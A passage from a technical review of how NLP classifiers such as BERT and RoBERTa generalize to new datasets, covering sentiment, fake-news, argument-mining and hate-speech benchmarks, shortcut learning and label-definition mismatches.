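| Bag of words | 80.6% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 63.7% |
| BERT-base | 91.9% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| BERT-large | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

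When BERT-base is trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, or the reverse, it scores 4.3 points lower than when it is trained on the corpus it is tested on. The LSTM scores 12 points lower on IMDb and 24 points lower on SST-2. When both models are trained and tested on IMDb, the LSTM is less than two points behind BERT-base, so the held-out score is almost no help in predicting how much more the LSTM will drop on the other corpus.

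With milder shifts, the older models do nearly as well as BERT. When models were trained on reviews of one type of restaurant (American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese) and tested on another, BERT-base's accuracy changed by −2.0 to +1.2 points and the LSTM's by −5.8 to +1.6. Larger shifts hurt BERT too. In predicting Amazon star ratings, it generalized well among men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

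The largest drops came in a task where the model rates how similar two sentences are, scored by correlation with human ratings. An LSTM trained on image captions fell from 0.76 to 0.38 on video captions, while RoBERTa stayed at 0.94. BERT-base trained on news headlines fell from 0.87 to 0.70 on another set of news sentences. But a BERT-base trained on that second set reached only 0.79 there, so about half the drop is because the second set is harder.

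Hendrycks and colleagues also looked at what makes a pretrained model more robust:

- **Size.** BERT-large scores higher than BERT-base on both film corpora, but its drop from source to target is no smaller.
- **Distillation.** DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. In a reading-comprehension test that moved from CNN articles to Daily Mail articles, it lost 10.2 points, against 6.6 for BERT-base. On the restaurant reviews it held up about as well as BERT.
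- **Pretraining data.** RoBERTa-large usually loses less than BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more diverse pretraining data.

Pretraining helps because it relates words that the labelled data do not connect. If the training reviews often contain "dull" but never "tedious", a bag-of-words model learns a weight for "dull" and nothing about "tedious". A pretrained network already represents the two words similarly, since they occur in similar contexts, so what it learns about one largely applies to the other. This can't be the full explanation, because word2vec and GloVe vectors have the same property. GloVe was also trained on far more text than BERT, roughly 840 billion tokens against 3 billion, yet the models built on GloVe transferred worse. BERT's ability to represent a word in context probably also matters, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave the question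 open.

### What happens with harder targets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that the shifts in earlier studies were too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets. They looked for targets that differed clearly from the source and on which a classifier trained on the source performed much worse. To measure similarity, they used SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors. By this measure, IMDb and SST have a similarity of 84.62 out of 100, so the shift between them is small.

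The table shows their results for sentiment and language inference. The fine-tuned model is T5-base, which has an encoder like BERT's and a second half that generates text. GPT-3.5-turbo received only instructions.

| Test set | Fine-tuned T5-base | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews (source) | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| DynaSent | 47.4% | 74.5% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9% | 68.3% |
| SST | 75.2% | 77.0% |
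| MNLI (source) | 89.4% | 68.8% |
| ANLI | 36.2% | 46.8% |
| ContractNLI | 37.1% | 50.8% |
| WANLI | 63.3% | 49.0% |

These drops are far larger than those in the film-review table, but the two studies do not contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues also found only small drops from Amazon to Yelp and IMDb, and they left those two datasets out of BOSS. Because they chose targets partly for the size of the drop, BOSS shows how badly a classifier can do on a plausible target but gives little information about how it does on an average one.

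Some of the difference also comes from the labels. BERT-base trained on IMDb scored 87.6% on SST-2, which has only positive and negative examples, while the sentiment datasets in BOSS also have a neutral class. A neutral product review often mixes praise with complaints, but a neutral tweet may express no opinion. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from differences in what "neutral" means across datasets. GPT-3.5's better scores don't rule this out, because it never learned what "neutral" means in the Amazon data.

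Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned small models work best on data like their training set, and that large language models are usually better on other data. WANLI is an exception, where the fine-tuned model is 14 points ahead. They also warn that the large models may have seen these public datasets in pretraining.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested both models and people on unfamiliar data, using fifteen target datasets for eight tasks. BERT-base's average score fell from 82.1 on the source datasets to 64.1 on the targets. People who were given instructions and a few examples from each source dataset also did worse on the targets. Their average fell from 87.1 to 80.1, perhaps because the targets are harder or their labels follow different conventions.

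The average combines tasks with very different results. On the four sentiment targets, people scored 92.4%, RoBERTa-base 92.8% and BERT-base 89.4%. When judging whether sentences are grammatical, BERT-base scored 17.7 and people 59.0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, found a similar division when they fine-tuned 19 models on datasets commonly used to study robustness. For 14 pairs of source and target, at least one model scored above 90% on the source and lost no more than three points on the target. This criterion is lenient because only one of the 19 models had to meet it, but in most of the 14 pairs a small model did. Sentiment classifiers also held up on test sets designed to be difficult, but nearly all the pairs for paraphrase detection and claim verification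 had large drops.

### Whether held-out scores predict the rest

A developer who cannot test on the target data has to choose a classifier by its score on held-out source data. This usually works when the candidates are different pretrained networks. Yang and colleagues found that networks with higher source scores also had higher target scores on most tasks, and that the relation was roughly linear. The exception was MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, where networks with higher source scores tended to have lower target scores. They suspect that a small test set may explain this.

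Yuan and colleagues found several patterns:

- In the simplest pattern, target accuracy rises steadily with source accuracy, but more slowly. Better classifiers then have larger drops even though they do better on both datasets.
- In question answering, target scores barely improve at first, then rise quickly once the source score passes a certain point.
- In language inference, target accuracy first falls and then rises. Yuan and colleagues suggest that middling classifiers learn to detect word overlap, while stronger ones get past it.
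- In one toxicity test, target accuracy fell steadily as source accuracy rose. The target consisted of comments altered to fool classifiers, so greater reliance on shortcuts would help on the source and hurt on the target.

None of this makes small differences in held-out scores informative, as the 100 BERTs in the previous section showed.

The classifier with the best held-out score may also do best on a new dataset, yet still perform poorly there. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) compares six encoders fine-tuned on ADNI, a North American study of Alzheimer's disease. ModernBERT did best on both ADNI and BrainLat, a Latin American dataset. But with three diagnostic classes, its accuracy on BrainLat was only 40%, compared with 69% after full fine-tuning on BrainLat. The ADNI-trained model's AUROC on BrainLat was 0.44, slightly worse than random guessing,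 so changing the decision thresholds would not have fixed the problem.

The direction of transfer also matters. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), detectors trained on the harder of two datasets did about as well on the easier one, but those trained on the easier dataset did much worse on the harder one.

### Fake news and the missing signal

In one comparison, pretraining seemed to make transfer worse. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, trained six transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, and six older models on each of five fake-news datasets, using only headlines or single statements. The transformers had the best held-out accuracy on every dataset, but their F1 scores were mostly close to 50 on the four datasets they hadn't been trained on. Iceland found that older methods transferred better, particularly AdaBoost, which combines fifty one-word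 rules.

The transformers clearly failed, but it is doubtful that AdaBoost succeeded. Iceland highlights AdaBoost's F1 scores of at least 74.8 on two datasets, FakeNewsNet and a COVID-19 collection. F1 here treats "true" as the positive class, and true items make up 75% of one dataset and 66% of the other. A program that always answered "true" would get F1 scores of about 86 and 80, respectively.

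AdaBoost may have been doing something close to that. For three of the training sets, Iceland found that between 12% and 26% of the headlines in these two datasets contained at least one of AdaBoost's fifty words. The rest contain none of those words, so AdaBoost must give them all the same answer.

A further test in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* points to the same conclusion. The test used a language model to write new headlines for fake articles. AdaBoost caught 47% of these in one dataset and 17% in the other, while BERT caught 60% and 57%. Some of the older models did much better, and a nearest-neighbour classifier caught 89% in the first dataset. But the test included no true headlines, so a program that always answered "fake" would have scored 100%, and a high score may only show that a classifier favours that answer.

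BERT scored 98.7% on held-out headlines from ISOT, where the true articles come from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged as unreliable. It scored 63.0% on LIAR, where all the statements come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which judged them individually. The gap suggests that BERT did well on ISOT by recognising publishers. In a third dataset, the word "york" alone separated reliable from unreliable headlines with about 80% accuracy on the training data. "Breitbart" was another of AdaBoost's strongest words, so many headlines probably included the outlet's name.

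This also explains why film reviews transfer so much better than fake-news headlines. A review usually states the reviewer's opinion in words that mean much the same in another corpus, whereas the truth of a headline depends on events outside the text. In the two-feature example from the first section, film reviews have a strong signal that competes with any shortcuts, while fake-news headlines have a weak signal and, in datasets like ISOT, a very strong shortcut. On such datasets, a more capable encoder can raise the held-out score by recognising the publisher's style more reliably.

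### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also reduce transfer when the training data contain no shortcut. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the classification layer. They proved that, in a simplified linear network, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing outside the training distribution when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

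For example, suppose a text has two clues with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained encoder already computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the classification layer multiplies the result by a weight *v*. In every training text, *x*₂ is zero. Linear probing gives *v* = 1, which is correct for both clues.

Fine-tuning starts with an untrained classification layer, say *v* = 0, and changes both *v* and the encoder's weight on *x*₁, called *b*, until *vb* = 1. With very small steps, *b*² − *v*² stays at its starting value of 1, which gives *b* = 1.27 and *v* = 0.79. The encoder's weight on *x*₂ stays the same because *x*₂ never appears in training. The classifier is perfect on texts like the training data, but its output is 21% too low when a text contains only the second clue. The encoder has adapted only to the first clue, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

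Their remedy is to train the classification layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, *v* would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, the loss would be zero, and nothing would move. They tested the three methods on image datasets, with these average accuracies:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
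| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping fine-tuning early did not fix the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the target data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

The evidence for text is weaker. When Yang and colleagues tried the three methods on MNLI with RoBERTa-base, linear probing did worst on both source and target data, and training the classification layer first improved the target score only slightly. Frozen text features may lack some of the information that language inference needs. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) presents an encoder designed to have better frozen features, but linear probing still trails full fine-tuning by about 13 points. Feature distortion may contribute to the drops in text classification,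 but the small gain from training the classification layer first suggests that it is not the main cause.

Training the classification layer first also affects the classifier's confidence. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that this layer's weights grow much larger during linear probing than during ordinary fine-tuning. Larger weights amplify changes in the features, so a smaller change to the encoder has the same effect on the output. They can also make the predicted probabilities less accurate, which matters if a developer uses them to set a threshold. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant before the softmax, can correct this.

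## Argument mining: seventeen datasets tested against each other

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of arguments from text such as debates, essays and scientific papers. A basic step is to decide whether a sentence is an argument. For example, "We chose MySQL over PostgreSQL primarily because it scales better" is an argument, but a notice that an event will be webcast is not. A classifier trained for this task seems as if it should transfer well to new subjects. Words such as "should" and "because" have the same function in a sentence about plastic waste as in one about school grades, so a classifier that had learned to recognise reasoning would not need to know the subject.

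Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested this expectation with a cross-dataset matrix of seventeen datasets.

### Seventeen comparable samples

The study started with 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024. Of these, 24 were dropped because they had no labels for individual sentences, had no simple distinction between arguments and other sentences, or were impossible to reproduce. Another 11 were too small or duplicated others. The remaining 17 contain about 345,000 sentences from sources as different as medical abstracts, presidential debates and company earnings calls.

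Each dataset supplied 850 arguments and 850 other sentences, split into 1,020 for training, 340 for choosing settings and 340 for testing. The equal classes matter because arguments originally make up 2% of the sentences in CE, a Wikipedia dataset, and 83% of those in AFS, which comes from online debates. With balanced samples, a change in class proportions cannot explain a drop in macro F1. Random guessing scores 0.5, and giving every sentence the same label scores 0.33.

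Three of the four models were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The fourth, WRAP, was meant to generalise better. Feger's doctoral thesis, *The Limits of Progress* (2025), describes how he and Dietze built it from BERTweet, a BERT-style model pretrained on tweets. They took labelled tweets from their own dataset, TACO, and replaced names and topic words, so that a headline about Elon Musk became one about someone called Wenger. They then trained the model on pairs of these altered tweets. Training moved the vectors of two tweets together if the tweets matched both in whether they drew an inference and in whether they gave information, and moved them apart otherwise.

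### What the matrix shows

The table shows seven rows and seven columns of the 17 by 17 matrix. Each cell gives the highest macro F1 that any of the four models scored on that pair of datasets.

| Trained on | ABSTRCT | ARGUMINSCI | SCIARK | PE | USELEC | AEC | TACO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | **0.89** | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
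| ARGUMINSCI (computer graphics papers) | 0.77 | **0.84** | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SCIARK (scientific literature) | 0.82 | 0.59 | **0.83** | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| PE (persuasive essays) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.73 | **0.78** | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| USELEC (presidential debates) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | **0.74** | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| AEC (online debates) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 | **0.96** | 0.46 |
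| TACO (tweets) | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.57 | **0.88** |

The matrix's diagonal averages 0.79, and the other cells average about 0.62. Feger and colleagues report that 97% of the transfers score below the diagonal's average, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5. Any single model averages lower than the matrix does, since each cell shows only the best of four models' scores.

Eight transfers beat the average score for training and testing on the same dataset, but they are less impressive than they look. In seven of them, the model is WRAP and the test set is TACO, which was already familiar because WRAP had been trained on altered copies of TACO tweets and their labels. The eighth is the 0.82 from SCIARK to ABSTRCT, which both contain scientific writing labelled for claims.

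A high held-out score did not indicate good transfer. Classifiers trained on the three datasets with the lowest held-out scores (between 0.65 and 0.68) averaged 0.64 on the other datasets, slightly better than the overall average. The classifier trained on AEC had the highest held-out score but transferred by far the worst.

Two features of the set-up affect these numbers in opposite directions. Feger and colleagues chose the learning rate for each transfer using labelled examples from the target dataset, which a developer facing new data would not have, so the transfer results look slightly too good. But they trained each classifier on only 1,020 sentences, in batches of 32 for three epochs, which gives 96 updates to the weights. Some of the original datasets have more than 20,000 sentences, and classifiers trained on all of them might transfer better. The matrix compares the datasets fairly,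 but it does not measure how well a classifier can transfer when trained on all the available data.

### Deleting half of each sentence

Feger and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by deleting function words (such as "the", "against" and "because"), other discourse markers and punctuation. This removed about half the words. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The remaining words mostly show what the sentence is about, so a classifier that recognises arguments by their structure should do much worse on them.

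The table shows the average macro F1 before and after the deletion, for training on one dataset and for training on sixteen.

| Model | One dataset, full text | One dataset, after deletion | Sixteen datasets, full text | Sixteen datasets, after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
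| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

With one training dataset, BERT lost two points and RoBERTa none. Feger and colleagues conclude that the standard models rely on content words tied to the topics of their training data, and that WRAP relies on them less.

This conclusion is shaky for the transfers because those scores could not have fallen much. The averages in the first two columns seem to include the diagonal, since the significance tests cover all 289 cells. Without the diagonal, BERT's average on full text is about 0.57, only seven points better than guessing. A classifier that had learned nothing useful for the target dataset would also score about the same before and after the deletion, whatever it had relied on in the source dataset.

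The scores on the diagonal, where models are trained and tested on the same dataset, are more informative. The best ones average 0.79 on full text and 0.73 after the deletion, so roughly three quarters of the advantage over guessing remains. The best score falls only from 0.89 to 0.87 on ABSTRCT, and from 0.79 to 0.78 on UKP, which draws on mixed web sources. Content words are therefore enough to achieve most of the held-out performance.

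That does not prove that the original classifiers used them. Feger writes in the thesis that the experiments "were repeated" with content words only, which suggests that he and his co-authors trained new classifiers on the shortened sentences. If so, the test shows what a classifier can do with only content words, and one given the full text might still have used "because" and "therefore".

Content words can also be legitimate evidence of an argument. One ABSTRCT sentence says that doctors should therefore consider a single dose of radiotherapy as the treatment of choice for painful bone metastases. Without the function words, "considered", "treatment" and "choice" remain, and a reader could still guess that the sentence is a recommendation. The deletion test does not distinguish such words from shortcuts, such as the name of a disease that happens to appear more often in arguments.

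AEC's labels depend on whether a sentence contains "so", "if", "but", "first" or "I agree that". BERT learns this rule almost perfectly and scores 0.96. After the deletion, the four models score between 0.51 and 0.59, the largest drop of any dataset. By the logic of the test, the AEC classifiers depend most on the language of argument, but they score at most 0.56 on any other dataset, and classifiers trained elsewhere score at most 0.63 on AEC. A large drop after deletion can therefore mean that a classifier has learned a few markers that are no more useful on other datasets than topic words.

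Earlier work makes a stronger case for topic shortcuts by restricting the vocabulary in the opposite way. In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) trained a model only on function words and a few common content words. On topics far from the training topics, it did better than a state-of-the-art model designed for transfer between topics. Since the model with fewer words did better, the larger vocabulary must have contained something that misled the other model.

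### Training on sixteen datasets at once

In a second experiment, Feger and colleagues used a leave-one-dataset-out protocol, training on sixteen datasets and testing on the seventeenth. BERT's average score rose from 0.58 to 0.64. They argue that training on several datasets improves generalisation and reduces reliance on shortcuts.

The scores improved, but the reason is unclear. The combined training set is sixteen times as large, with about 16,300 sentences instead of 1,020. At three epochs, the classifier also gets sixteen times as many updates, and Tu and colleagues found that longer training alone helped BERT learn the exceptions to a shortcut in language inference. Feger and colleagues don't report testing a combined set of 1,020 sentences, about 64 from each dataset, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of size. They chose the learning rate on target data in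 both experiments, so that choice is less of a concern here.

The paper's evidence for reduced reliance on shortcuts is that the deletion now lowers BERT's score by three points instead of two, and RoBERTa's by three instead of none. But the same table shows that joint training also helps on the shortened sentences. BERT gains six points on full text and five after the deletion. DistilBERT gains seven on both, and WRAP gains more after the deletion than before it. So most of the improvement is available from content words alone. The classifiers may have learned words that are associated with arguments in many datasets, such as verbs of recommending or concluding, which would help them classify sentences without any grasp of how arguments work.

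A developer could also choose one good source dataset instead of combining sixteen. For each target, the best single source in the matrix can be compared with the best result from joint training, again taking the best of the four models:

| Training data | Average macro F1 on the target |
| --- | --- |
| One dataset, average over all sources | 0.62 |
| Sixteen datasets together | 0.68 |
| One dataset, best source for each target | 0.72 |

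The best single source beats joint training on sixteen of the seventeen targets and ties on the other. This comparison favours the single source, because picking the highest of sixteen noisy scores after seeing the results inflates that score by a few points. A developer without labelled target data also would not know which source to pick. Joint training therefore protects against a bad choice of source, but this experiment provides no evidence that a model learns more from the mixture than from the most suitable dataset in it.

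Training on a mixture of datasets sometimes made performance considerably worse. A classifier trained on ABSTRCT alone scored 0.77 on ARGUMINSCI. After training on ABSTRCT and fifteen other datasets together, the best of the four models scored only 0.59. One plausible reason is that the classifier learned different ideas of what an argument is from the other datasets.

### Seventeen definitions of an argument

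Eleven of the seventeen datasets label claims, but some of their makers defined a claim as any argumentative statement, others as a conclusion, and others as a stance on a topic. UKP's annotators looked for evidence or reasoning that supports or opposes a topic, while TACO's looked for an inference. Because of this label-definition mismatch, a sentence like "We should ban nuclear power", which takes a stance but gives no reason, could be labeled an argument in one dataset and not in another.

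Feger and colleagues accept that definitions are part of the problem. They point out that the classifiers missed arguments more often than they raised false alarms, catching 56% of the arguments and correctly rejecting 74% of the other sentences. This pattern fits a difference in definitions, but it would also appear if the classifiers defaulted to "no argument" whenever the cues they learned in training were missing, or if the decision threshold were too high for the new data. AUROC scores would help rule out a threshold problem, but the study reports only macro F1.

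In the matrix, classifiers tested on the eleven claim datasets average 0.77 when trained on the same dataset, 0.65 when trained on a different claim dataset, and 0.61 when trained on the remaining datasets, leaving out AEC. By this rough comparison, sharing the broad category of "claim" recovers about four of the sixteen points lost. Finer differences between definitions of a claim could account for more of the loss.

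A better test would label the same sentences under several definitions. Feger, Boland, Dietze and Julia Romberg organised such a test in 2026 as a competition within Touché, a yearly series on argumentation systems. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026) gave participants training data from ten of the seventeen datasets. The main test used 340 anonymised tweets from TACO, each labelled three times, under the guidelines for TACO, the PE essays and the USELEC debates.

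The table shows three of the eight entries. The RoBERTa and Mistral systems were fine-tuned and also received information about the guidelines. The third system extracts context for each sentence and passes it to GPT-5.2.

| Test data | RoBERTa | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten familiar datasets, average | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| PE essays | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Tweets, PE guidelines | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
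| USELEC debates | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Tweets, USELEC guidelines | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Tweets, TACO guidelines | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

With the guidelines unchanged, RoBERTa's score fell nine points from essays to tweets and nine points from debates to tweets. It fell another seven points on the same tweets under TACO's guidelines, which none of the ten training datasets used. The change of text and the change of guidelines therefore both seem to matter, and for RoBERTa the text mattered slightly more. Mistral shows the same pattern with larger drops. It had the best average of all eight entries on the familiar datasets and the worst on the tweets.

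GPT-5.2 did better on the tweets than on the essays and debates, so the tweets were not simply harder. The split between text and definition is still approximate, because with 340 tweets each score has a standard error of two to three points. New annotators may also have read the PE and USELEC guidelines differently from the original annotators, in which case some of the nine points would reflect a difference in definitions.

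GPT-5.2's weakest result also suggests that scores depend heavily on annotation conventions. It scored 0.48 on FINARG, a dataset of earnings calls for which Touché supplied no annotation guidelines. RoBERTa, which could learn from labelled examples, scored 0.67. Another team refined its prompts by studying the errors they produced, and its best entry also reached 0.67.

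## Hate speech: datasets that sample and label differently

Researchers who label hate speech, like those who label arguments, often use the same name for different things. They also have to search for hateful posts, because such posts are rare, and their search methods leave shortcuts in the data.

### How a hate-speech dataset is made

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain only 10 to 300 abusive ones, so most teams search where they expect to find more. Waseem and Hovy (2016), whose dataset is one of the most widely used, searched Twitter for 17 terms. Davidson and colleagues (2017) used a lexicon of hateful words. Other teams collected text from Facebook pages on divisive topics or from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

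A dataset can also change after its release. Waseem and Hovy released tweet identifiers instead of texts, so later users get only the tweets still online. Wiegand and colleagues worked with 16,165 tweets, of which 35% were abusive. In late 2018, Arango, Pérez and Poblete could recover only 14,949, of which 32% were hateful (*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, 2019). Deletions and account suspensions seem to have removed hateful tweets faster than harmless ones.

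Annotators then judge each post, usually without seeing the conversation around it. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), most teams define their categories but don't explain how to apply them. Davidson and colleagues told annotators to think about the context in which a tweet might appear, so different annotators may imagine different contexts. The categories also vary. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts 47 labels in 69 datasets.

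### Football commentators and prolific authors

Many tweets in the Waseem dataset discuss whether women should be football commentators, often in sexist terms. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they predict abuse in this dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, a nearly random sample of Twitter, the top words were swear words and slurs.

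They then trained a FastText classifier on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but at most 5% were, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong. FastText is much simpler than BERT, but any model trained on this dataset could learn the same shortcut.

The table shows part of their cross-dataset matrix, in macro F1. The Kaggle data come from Wikipedia discussions and the Kumar data from Facebook.

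| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Waseem | Kumar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle (nearly random) | **0.88** | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Founta (nearly random) | 0.85 | **0.87** | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Waseem (keyword search) | 0.61 | 0.61 | **0.80** | 0.55 |
| Kumar (selected pages) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 | **0.70** |

Classifiers transfer well between Kaggle and Founta, even though one dataset comes from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the contrast with other datasets to sampling. But the datasets also differ in how explicit the abuse is. About 76% of the abusive posts in Kaggle and Founta contain a known abusive word, compared with 44% in Waseem and 33% in Kumar, and such words are evidence of abuse almost anywhere. Class balance also differs, from 10% abusive in Kaggle to 58% in Kumar, which can lower macro F1 simply because a decision threshold set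 on one dataset doesn't suit another.

A classifier can also score well on the Waseem dataset by recognising a few prolific users instead of hate speech. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that recognised only the most prolific sexist author and the most prolific racist author would score a macro F1 of 0.87.

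They also re-examined two published LSTM-based classifiers, which had macro F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this dataset. One had learned its word vectors from all the tweets, including the test tweets. For the other, the developers had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet landed in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues corrected these errors, the scores fell to 0.73 and 0.80. The scores fell further, to 0.44 and 0.35, when they also made sure that no author appeared in both sets.

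To reduce the influence of prolific authors, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. They retrained two classifiers on this data and tested them on HatEval, a dataset of tweets about women and immigrants. F1 on the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other.

Most of this gain looks like the result of a lower threshold for calling a tweet hateful. The new training set was 42% hateful instead of 32%, and the classifiers flagged about 60% and 76% of the HatEval tweets, up from 8% and 9%. Since 42% of those tweets are hateful, always answering "hateful" would give an F1 of 0.59. Recall averaged over the two classes is a fairer measure, because it is 50% for any classifier that ignores the text. It went from 54% to 53% for the first classifier and from 53% to 60% for the second,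 so only the second got better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

### What BERT-style classifiers score now

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned BERT on three datasets and tested it on five. Measuring Hate Speech is the largest and covers many target groups. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, and the third dataset comes from Stormfront. ETHOS is a small set of social media comments, and HateCheck contains examples constructed to test how models handle specific cases, such as negation and replies that condemn hate. The scores are AUROC.

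| Trained on | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck | Average on the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring Hate Speech | **0.869** | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.663 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain | 0.666 | **0.866** | 0.777 | 0.711 | 0.600 | 0.688 |
| Stormfront | 0.601 | 0.663 | **0.845** | 0.737 | 0.659 | 0.665 |

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or class balance, so neither can explain these drops. The classifier trained on the broadest dataset transfers best, though that dataset is also the largest. Classifiers trained on the other two datasets score almost 0.8 on Stormfront, while a classifier trained on Stormfront scores only 0.6 on Measuring Hate Speech.

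Classifiers in other languages have similar trouble. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) reports that BanglaBERT, a BERT-style model for Bangla, had an F1 of 91.4% on benchmark data but 75.3% on new posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It scored 63.4% on implicit hate, which relies on sarcasm or emojis. The new set has only about 200 posts, so the figure for implicit hate is especially uncertain.

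### One post, two guidelines

Some of these errors would remain even if a classifier had learned no shortcuts, because datasets define hate speech differently. One of Wiegand and colleagues' examples of implicit abuse is a post claiming that Muslims, unlike Jews, marry children all the time. An annotator whose guidelines cover religious groups and negative stereotypes would label it hateful. HatEval covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so an annotator who applied its scope literally would label the post "not hateful", even if the two annotators agreed completely about what it says and how offensive it is.

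*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five aspects on which definitions of hate speech can differ: the range of target groups, dominance (roughly, whether the groups' relative power matters), who the speaker is, how the post refers to the group, and what consequences the post may have. For example, some definitions require incitement, while others include demeaning stereotypes.

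Suppose a target dataset has 1,000 posts, of which 400 are hateful under its guideline. Under the source guideline, those 400 are also hateful, and so are another 150 that attack groups the target guideline doesn't cover. A classifier that has learned the source definition perfectly will flag all 550, so its accuracy on the target dataset is 85% and its precision is 73%.

If the classifier gives the 150 extra posts the same scores as the other 400, no threshold can separate them. AUROC is then 0.875, because a quarter of the 600 negatives tie with the positives and each tie counts as half. If the source definition misses a share *a* of the target's positives and wrongly includes a share *b* of its negatives, a perfect source classifier has an AUROC of 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. More source data or a better encoder can't raise this limit. Exceeding it requires information about the target's definition,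 or departures from the source's definition that happen to suit the target.

A difference in strictness is less harmful. If the 150 extra posts were milder insults, and the classifier scored them below the other 400, AUROC would be 1 and a higher threshold would remove every error. Changing the threshold can therefore fix errors caused by a definition that is only stricter or looser, but a definition that covers different groups limits how well the classifier can rank the posts.

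This formula also suggests that differing definitions alone don't explain BERT's results. A perfect classifier would fall to 0.69, roughly BERT's average after training on HateXplain, only if the two definitions disagreed on about 31% of the hateful posts and 31% of the harmless ones.

Broad categories may suffer less from these disagreements. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models…*, compared 1,698 classifiers on nine datasets. Those trained to detect "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" text transferred better than those trained to detect "hate speech". One likely reason is that swear words and insults are often enough to identify the broad categories, whereas identifying hate speech also depends on the target.

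### A checklist in place of a single label

Girón and colleagues propose separating what a post says from whether it counts as hate speech. They give a large language model ten yes-or-no questions about each post, one at a time, and never ask whether the post is hateful. The questions cover:

- whether the post targets a protected group and is hostile to it
- slurs, dehumanising language and scapegoating
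- calls for discrimination, wishes of harm and incitement to violence
- whether the speaker endorses the message, as opposed to quoting or mocking it
- whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked

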